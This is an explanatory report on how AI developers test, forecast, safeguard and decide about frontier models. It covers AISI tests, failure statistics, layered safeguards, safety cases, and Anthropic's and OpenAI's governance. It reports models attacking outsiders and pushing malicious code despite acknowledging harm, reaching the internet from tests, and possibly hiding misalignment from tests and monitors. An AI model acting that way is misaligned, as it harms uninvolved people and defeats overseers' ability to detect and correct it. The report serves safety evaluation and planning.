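After about four facts about the target had been added, on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 facts added. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition therefore greatly reduced the attacks, which the facts about the target had barely affected. With only 25 samples, the remaining rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

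In its September assessment, Anthropic had varied the evidence in a similar way for two of its own incidents. The table compares the results.

| Model and incident | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, AISI's test | Up to 16 indications that the target was real and uninvolved | Its answers changed, but it attacked in every sample |
| Mythos 5, AISI's test | The same, plus an instruction not to attack | It attacked in 3 of 25 samples |
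| Mythos 5, Anthropic's incident | Clearer signs that it was on the real internet | It acknowledged possible harm more often, but acted much as before |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's incident | Unambiguous evidence of the real internet | It stopped |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic's incident | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It attacked significantly less often |

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting weak arguments because they allowed it to finish the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. This is only indirect evidence about a motive, and AISI had no access to details of the training. For planning,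 the gap between the model's answers and its actions matters more than the explanation, because a developer that had only asked Mythos 5 about such attacks might well have concluded that it would not carry them out.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

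To find out how common the behaviour was, AISI also wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and tested eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason given in the runs where it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
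| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult. In some runs, it had already developed and tested an attack. A more capable model with the same tendency might carry it out, and OpenAI's next two models did so more often. A developer that looked only at the final column of successes would have missed this warning sign.

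AISI's results all come from cybersecurity challenges, so they don't show how these models behave in other kinds of work. Commercial versions also have safeguards that were removed for the tests. Even so, AISI advises testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure.

### The statistics of rare failures

Testers can measure a tendency that appears in 60% of runs with a few dozen trials. The failures that worry planners most may be far rarer. If a model fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is:

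(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. In general, the upper limit at this confidence level is about three divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures.

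The last column of the table assumes that people run the model ten million times a month.

| Trials with no failure | The failure rate could still be | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 10 |

A company may be able to tolerate ten failures a month if each one only loses a file, but not if any of them could permanently disable its monitoring.

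A developer can run three million trials of a short question, but doing the same for a long job isn't practical. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours. At ten hours each, three million runs would take one copy of the model more than 3,400 years. Ten thousand copies working in parallel would need about four months, and by then the developer would probably have a newer model.

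The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 100 scenarios three times each, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the 300 results provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is nearer 3% than 1%. One failure in 300 independent trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

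Testers can set limits on the rates of rarer failures by dividing them into steps. Suppose a disaster requires a model to prepare an attack and then carry it out. If the model prepares no attacks in 3,000 ordinary trials, the rate of the first step is probably below one in a thousand. The testers can then place the model in a situation where it has already prepared an attack, much as AISI did in its replays, and run another 3,000 trials. If it never carries out the attack, the combined rate is probably below one in a million, after 6,000 trials instead of three million. The confidence is a little lower, because both limits have to hold. The method also assumes that the model behaves the same from an artificial starting point as from one it reached by itself, which testers can check only if it sometimes reaches that point unaided.

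### Why a clean result can mislead

These calculations cover only the situations the testers chose. A million clean trials of ten-minute jobs give little evidence of how a model will behave on a job that lasts two days, and OpenAI and Anthropic both found serious problems in kinds of work their tests had left out. One remedy is to draw test cases from records of real use, as OpenAI now tries to do, but no such records exist for a new kind of model. The developer then has to begin with limited use under close monitoring and treat those first weeks as part of the test.

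Testers may also put too little effort into drawing out what a model can do. Results depend on the number of attempts, the tools and the length of the session. The research group Epoch AI compared four measures of AI progress and found that progress sped up on three of them around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth showed no acceleration, possibly because it came from a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A developer that relied on such a test might see steady progress while its models were improving faster in normal use. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could handle, so its 8% score might have been higher in longer tests.

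Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can make them look safer or more dangerous than they are in use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this recognition or better training explains the newer Claude models' improvement. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determine its behaviour.

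A developer should report a clean result together with the conditions of the test: how many different situations the testers tried, how long the jobs were, what tools the model had, and how hard the testers worked to make it succeed. "No failures in 300 trials" is much stronger evidence if the trials were day-long jobs from real use than if they were short variations on one question.

### Forecasting a model's abilities

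Developers can test a model only once it exists. Some safeguards take longer to build than the advance warning that tests provide, so before training a model, developers also try to predict what it will be able to do.

The most established method uses pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers train several small models with increasing amounts of computing power, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the size they plan to build. In an invented example, the part of the loss that training can remove is 0.50 for the smallest model, 0.40 with ten times the computing power and 0.32 with a hundred times. Each tenfold increase removes a fifth of what remains, so each reduces the loss by less than the one before. The developer would predict about 0.26 at a thousand times the computing power and 0.20 at ten thousand.

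According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Predicted loss also does not identify which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Loss therefore gives planners only indirect evidence of when a model could evade a monitor.

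In 2026, even the loss stopped following its earlier trend. OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly so that developers could agree on shared safety measures. METR researchers analysed 13 of these models, all measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. A planner who had extended the old trend in February would have expected the next nine months' improvement to take more than five years:

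(0.156 × 0.75) ÷ 0.022 ≈ 5.3 years

The factor is uncertain, ranging from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The acceleration is less marked for Anthropic's models.

The next forecast depends on why progress sped up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, progress should slow once the company has caught up, but if AI systems are speeding up the research itself, the new rate could continue or increase. A few months of data from one company cannot settle this, so planners should prepare for the faster trend, which would let them finish early if progress slows.

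Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own showed a matching jump. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long written answers. Improving at this can raise test scores with little change in loss. A planner who forecast from capability scores would have been less surprised in 2026 than one who relied on loss, but would have missed a change in how fast the underlying models were improving.

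METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes with a 50% success rate, offers a more direct forecast. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, reports that METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, but that recent models pointed to about three and a half. Going from 20-hour to 320-hour tasks requires four doublings, which would take 28 months at the old rate and 14 at the new one. A company that had scheduled its safeguards by the old estimate would have half as long to prepare as it had planned.

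The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every three and a half months, an error that large moves the predicted date for reaching a given horizon by about four months in either direction. Extending the trend is also risky because multiplying the horizon by the same amount is not always equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *AI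 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure just as planners need those measurements more.

None of these methods predicts a model's tendencies. In AISI's scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 0% to 7% to 32% across three successive OpenAI models. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. A capability forecast can help a developer decide when its tests for tendencies must be ready, but the developer still has to run them on each new model.

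## Building safeguards ahead of need and arguing that they suffice

A developer can use its forecasts and tests to estimate when it will need stronger safeguards, and then has to build them in time. No safeguard works every time, so the developer builds several and relies on each to catch some of what the others miss. It also has to show that together they are good enough for the model it plans to use, although it has never seen the failure it most wants to prevent.

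### The layers at each stage

Alignment training makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful. Isolation separates the computers that train and run the model from outside networks, and permissions limit the files, tools and accounts it can use. Monitoring lets people notice harmful actions and step in. Security for the weights stops thieves from taking the model, and should also stop the model from copying itself to outside computers. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access to its weights, grant that access only temporarily, and plant fake weights to expose intruders.

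Engineers can build most of these layers before a stronger model exists and test them against attacks by today's models. Alignment is the exception, because nobody can finish aligning a model before training it.

OpenAI relies on different layers of safeguards as a model moves towards release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), summarizes the company's November account in detail.

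| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In employees' ordinary work, outside isolation | Alignment, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring |
| External deployment | With customers | Alignment, filters, and investigations after the event |

OpenAI does not think developers can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Models at this stage are only partly trained for safety, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person reads. Researchers also use them on a larger scale than customers do. For example, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

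The company therefore trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. If monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the work automatically.

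Staff can also stop research models from a central control system, which cuts off their output within 35 seconds of the order. Deciding to give the order can take much longer. In September, the monitoring system detected within 15 minutes that a research model had contacted an outside service, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work.

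In internal deployment, the model can no longer be fully isolated, because it needs access to the internet and the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure to do its job. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of past coding sessions. By default, employees who use its coding agent must also run an automatic reviewer that refers risky actions back to them. This is still probably the most delicate step, because the developer gives up isolation, its strongest barrier, and begins to depend on the model's alignment, mainly on the basis of further training and test results.

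Release brings many more users, some of whom want to use the model to cause harm. OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models. Its investigators look for patterns of misuse across accounts, and it limits some advanced cybersecurity and biology abilities to people it has vetted.

### What the layers cost

OpenAI's expanded monitoring, announced in August 2026, adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, which is the clearest published price for a safeguard. Monitoring is therefore about one-sixth of the total cost, not "a fifth of the machine", as Constantin (2026) calls it in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. For example, a company that spends $500 million a year running those models would spend another $100 million on monitoring, for a total of $600 million.

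OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Covering weaker models too would cost more, but a rule based on capability works only if OpenAI judges capability correctly. Constantin reports that OpenAI had underestimated the capability of the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and so was not running monitoring on it.

Safeguards also take staff time and interrupt work. Responders to a high-priority alert at OpenAI have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Isolation also slows researchers down, which is harder to quantify. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management before the final training run to minimize the burden. OpenAI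 had to do some of this work late, and paused part of its training for two weeks in August while it strengthened its safeguards.

### When safeguards fail together

Two safeguards that each miss 10% of failures together miss only 1% if their misses are independent. If both miss the same failures, 10% still get through, the same as with one safeguard alone.

Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. If *r* is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the joint miss rate is:

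0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09*r*

| Correlation | Failures that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If two safeguards each miss 10% of failures, even a weak correlation of 0.1 between their misses nearly doubles the number of failures that get past both. Adding more safeguards of the same kind may not help much. Suppose every safeguard misses the same 5% of failures, and each also misses some of the rest independently, for a total of 10%. Two safeguards together then miss 5.3% of all failures, and a third lowers this only to 5.0%. If the safeguards were fully independent, the third would lower the rate from 1% to 0.1%.

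Safeguards that seem separate can share a weakness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how this happened in three of Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet, Anthropic had deliberately turned off their cyber safeguards, and the models were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Isolation, filters and alignment were therefore all weak or absent at the same time. The filters were off because these were cybersecurity tests, which also tempted the models to attack. Underestimating a model's ability can have a similar effect, because a company may then leave monitoring off and trust a sandbox that is too weak.

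It is hard to show by testing that two safeguards fail independently. Suppose engineers plant 300 harmful changes in a company's code. The first safeguard misses 30 of them, and the second catches 27 of those 30. The second safeguard's miss rate on the 30 looks like 10%, as independence would predict, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The two safeguards together could therefore miss anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.7% of such changes. More trials would narrow the range, but only for the kinds of failure the engineers thought to plant, so they would not reveal a blind spot that the engineers share with the people who built the safeguards. A capable model trying to evade the safeguards would also look for the gaps they have in common.

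Developers do better to choose safeguards that fail for different reasons. OpenAI's central stop works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher having written a stop function. According to 日本時事新聞, frontier research models also stop producing output if the control system itself goes down. A backup that an agent cannot reach is likewise less likely to fail along with the other safeguards.

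How a company responds to a caught attempt also matters. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and the company only blocks the ones it catches, a model that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). If the company shuts the model down after the first attempt it catches, the chance stays at 1%. In this example, shutting the model down therefore helps more than adding another safeguard that only blocks.

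### Planning a safeguard that nobody can build yet

Some safeguards need research before anyone can build them. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a public plan for this research. The plan, called the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, sets dated goals in security, misuse prevention, alignment and policy. Many of these goals require several departments to work together, and the company hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function".

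Anthropic had tried something similar in October 2024, when it published non-binding plans for safeguards it was still building, called ASL-3. Those safeguards are now in use, but in May 2025 the company narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Planners who measure progress against a published standard therefore have to check whether it has changed.

The Roadmap's most ambitious project is a research environment secure enough to resist the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic promised to choose one or more long-term projects, then to list the components this one would need and estimate the cost and time, but it did not promise to build the environment by a certain date. It also planned a very small mock-up to find out how much the security would slow people down. The strategy is to pay for design early and leave the expensive construction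 for later. The work can also show that a safeguard will take too long. In May, initial discussions left Anthropic sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. But by October, after building prototypes, it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

The table combines the current Roadmap with the archive of former goals in Anthropic's *Previous goals*.

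| Goal | Target date | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three long-term security projects | April 1, 2026 | Started two by April 2 |
| Study how data-retention rules affect safety | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29, with no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Counted as met by July 8 |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need | May 15, 2026, moved to September 30 | Broadly met, but with little work on physical security |
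| Build a prototype that checks whether outputs come from the right model weights | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Beat outside testers at finding ways past its filters | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks by users | January 1, 2027 | Open |
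| Record and analyse all critical AI development inside the company | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open |

Anthropic grades its own progress, and the grades are most convincing where it set a clear test beforehand. For example, it aimed to build an internal method that found at least as many serious weaknesses in its filters as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It then tested its automated system on eight questions about biological weapons, each against three generations of filters. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations, and took a day or two compared with the outsiders' weeks or months.

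That result concerns misuse. Anthropic did less well on the goal most relevant to loss of control, which was based on Claude's constitution. It had been highly confident of achieving most of its alignment assessments, but admits it challenged its own alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It also stopped routinely checking its training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to drop the checks, but Anthropic retired the whole goal and has not yet set another for alignment.

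The dates are also tight. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Two of the open goals are due only weeks before then, and the security improvements are due up to several months after. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these are public goals, not commitments. Anthropic can move a date, as it did in May to prioritize more immediate security work. It logs each change, so outsiders can at least count how often this happens.

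### The parts of a safety case

Once a safeguard exists, the developer has to argue in a safety case that it is good enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie such a case to a given context. The same model might be safe in a sandbox and dangerous with access to a company's code. For the coding agent that speeds up safety tests, a company could build the case in four steps:

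1. State a claim narrow enough to check. For the next three months, this version of the agent can work on the testing code without making a harmful change that staff fail to find and reverse within a day.
2. Give the argument for it. The agent cannot edit the safety tests themselves, a monitor and an engineer check every change before it takes effect, and the company keeps a copy of the code that the agent cannot reach.
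3. Attach evidence to each part of the argument. Testers used the agent's login to try to edit the safety tests and failed. Engineers planted harmful changes and counted how many got through. Staff practised restoring deleted code and timed themselves.
4. List the conditions under which the case lapses. These might include a new version of the model, wider permissions, a broken monitor, more changes than the engineers can read, or any incident that the argument had ruled out.

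The fourth step is easy to neglect because a case that was sound when staff wrote it can fail even if nobody changes the document. In its summary of tests on Mythos 5, Anthropic kept its overall rating of alignment risk at low, but noted that the general release of Fable 5 had created new pathways to harm. A safeguard can also stop working unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, Anthropic found that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had contained a gap for eleven months. Somebody therefore has to check regularly that the conditions the case depends on still hold.

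Safety cases came to AI from other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies to produce and share them, and suggested that governments might one day use them to judge whether companies comply with regulation. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody had predicted.

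### Anthropic's case on misalignment

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest published example. They grew out of a trial report in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. At that time, Anthropic's policy required a formal case about misalignment only once a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to be sure that its models had not crossed that threshold. To avoid depending on that judgment, it had already promised to write a report on each much stronger model, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

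Anthropic's second full *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mainly considers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic uses both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The misalignment section covers the risk that a model might misuse its access inside an organisation in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself outside the organisation. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

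The section makes eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get round Anthropic's oversight methods. The next three are about the likelihood of harmful misalignment. Anthropic expects little harm from the kinds it has already seen, thinks severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and expects little harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The fifth and sixth are that if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, the company would probably prevent it. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

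The conclusion depends mostly on the first claim. Anthropic's evidence is largely that it has not seen severe misalignment, which means little if the models could have hidden it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance before any tests that a model is severely misaligned, and that a well-behaved model always passes. The table gives the chance that the model is severely misaligned after it has passed every test.

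| Chance that a misaligned model would go unnoticed | Chance that a model with a clean record is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

A clean record lowers the estimated risk to about a ninth of its original level if a misaligned model would almost certainly have been detected, but hardly changes the estimate if such a model could usually avoid detection.

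The claims about prevention depend on the same premise, since a model that can hide from tests may also be able to hide from monitoring. Both lines of defence could therefore fail if that premise is wrong. If the model's chance of getting past the monitors equals its chance of going unnoticed in tests, the combined risk is about 0.1% (1.1% × 10%) when that chance is 10%. When it is 80%, the combined risk is about 6.5% (8.2% × 80%), or roughly 60 times as high.

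Anthropic seems aware of this. The first limitation it lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also warns that they may recognise tests more often, and that some misalignment may be harder to find, than it expects. If a model had severe, general misalignment that nobody had noticed, Anthropic thinks it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its conclusion in that case relies mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely.

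The argument also assumes that developers look for failures in the right place. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of records, and in August staff found a fourth incident there, dating from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This wider search is much better evidence, but a Claude model read the 9.2 million records flagged in the first stage, so the result depends partly on Claude reporting honestly on other Claude models. For the same reason, the review by Claude included in the August report adds little.

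A more direct test is to train models to be misaligned and hide it, then see whether Anthropic's usual assessment catches them. Anthropic has done this, but less than its Roadmap called for. The retired alignment goal therefore included work that would have tested the most important premise in the Risk Report. Even if the assessment caught every such model, some doubt would remain, because a model deliberately trained to deceive may be easier to catch than one that becomes deceptive in ordinary training. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was over the alignment assessment's sensitivity, meaning how likely it is to detect a problem that exists.

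### When the developer writes its own case

The company that writes the safety case usually wants to use the model, so its staff may look harder for evidence that supports the claim than for evidence against it, even if they are honest. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Nothing in the format forces a company to stop. Mythos 5 and Model 2 were in heavy use when Anthropic raised its risk rating.

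One reply is that nobody outside the company knows enough to write the first draft. Outsiders also can't easily criticise an argument that hasn't been written down. Because Anthropic set out its claims and limitations, critics can see that they should focus on covert capabilities. The August report also discloses the higher rating and the gap in the filter, which a pure sales document would have left out.

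Outside reviewers can supply some of the missing scepticism. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report from its text alone. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes embedding outside assessors in the company.

A developer can also have its own staff challenge its argument that a model is safe. Two Anthropic researchers who had not written the pilot report published a review alongside it. In a stronger version, a second team would get the same evidence and write the best argument that the model is unsafe, before anyone decides whether to use the model. If the two arguments differ mainly over one premise, the company knows to test that premise next.

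## Deciding whether to continue, slow down or stop

Once a developer has its test results and an argument about its safeguards, it has to decide what to do with the model. It usually has options between continuing as planned and stopping everything. It can keep training but hold back its largest run, allow only the work that meets a stricter security standard, or finish a model and not release it. OpenAI did all of these between July and October 2026, and Anthropic paused some training too, for reasons that their published promises only partly explain.

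### Who decides

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then decides. That person may reject the group's advice and may accept the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

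Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors.

At both companies, the chief executive makes or shares the decision and is also responsible for revenue. An advisory group can warn the chief executive about a danger but can't require action. The board can require it, if it learns of the disagreement before the model is in use.

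The people in these posts also change. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams there, had both recently left when the company announced its first pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI releases a model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a new officer may interpret that standard differently from their predecessor.

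Formal procedures also cover release better than training. OpenAI's governance framework applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. A training run already under way continues unless somebody intervenes, and in an emergency, intervening falls to the staff on duty. OpenAI requires them to pause an activity if they can't quickly dismiss a top-priority alert. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is right for a decision that people have to make quickly and with little information.

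### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record of any conditional commitment in the industry. The 2023 version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each matched to what a model could do. Anthropic would pause if a model reached the abilities of the next level before that level's safeguards were ready. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

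Anthropic hoped that the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that competitors would copy it. Each time a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic also expected to present its evidence publicly and urge governments and other companies to act as well. By the time the hardest safeguards became necessary, it expected governments to be helping to build them.

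The first part worked reasonably well. Anthropic developed better filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply with ASL-3, and it put the ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and some governments later required such documents.

The effort to persuade outsiders failed, largely because nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Once Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic could handle this uncertainty internally by applying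 the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but the uncertainty gave outsiders little reason to do the same.

Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the next set of safeguards looked too difficult for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report on protecting model weights describes SL5, a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers. The report says that SL5 is "currently not possible" and that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to pause until it met such a standard might have to pause for years.

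Anthropic says it could have kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. In February 2026 it instead published version 3.0, which replaced the old requirements with public goals and regular risk reports, and turned the most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the change as dialling back Anthropic's earlier agreement to pause.

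| Date | What Anthropic changed | Effect on the promise to stop |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Published the first policy | Pause if a model outgrows its safeguards |
| October 2024 | Dropped the fixed safety buffer and made self-copying a "checkpoint" | Fewer test results lead automatically to new safeguards |
| May 2025 | Put ASL-3 into use, after narrowing its security standard | Kept, but against a lower standard |
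| February 2026 | Separated its own plans from its advice to the industry | No general promise to stop alone |
| April and July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research | Alters when extra security work and review fall due |

Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper argued for conditional commitments, had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. He wrote that he had been pushing for it for about a year, partly because some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers weren't making similar commitments, though he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it couldn't.

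Mowshowitz answered that many people had acted on that impression. If someone took a job at Anthropic or defended it in public because it had promised not to go ahead when that would be dangerous, they gave the company something in return for the promise. On this view, the right to revise the policy doesn't settle the matter, and nobody should rely much on the company's next promise.

Both have a point, but the timing matters more than the wording. Anthropic kept its commitment while the safeguards were manageable and withdrew it as it approached the levels where they might not be. The company openly says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Outsiders should therefore expect a voluntary promise to hold only while keeping it is roughly as hard as the company expected when it made it. Such a promise is still useful, since ASL-3 safeguards might have arrived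 later without Anthropic's, but it is least reliable for the most dangerous models.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have written down what they may do if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

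In Appendix A of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also commits to delay development if it believes both that it is in the lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It doesn't promise to delay if it is level with a rival or behind.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the clause covers | Lowering safeguards | Delaying development |
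| What it depends on | A rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a lead and sees a significant risk |
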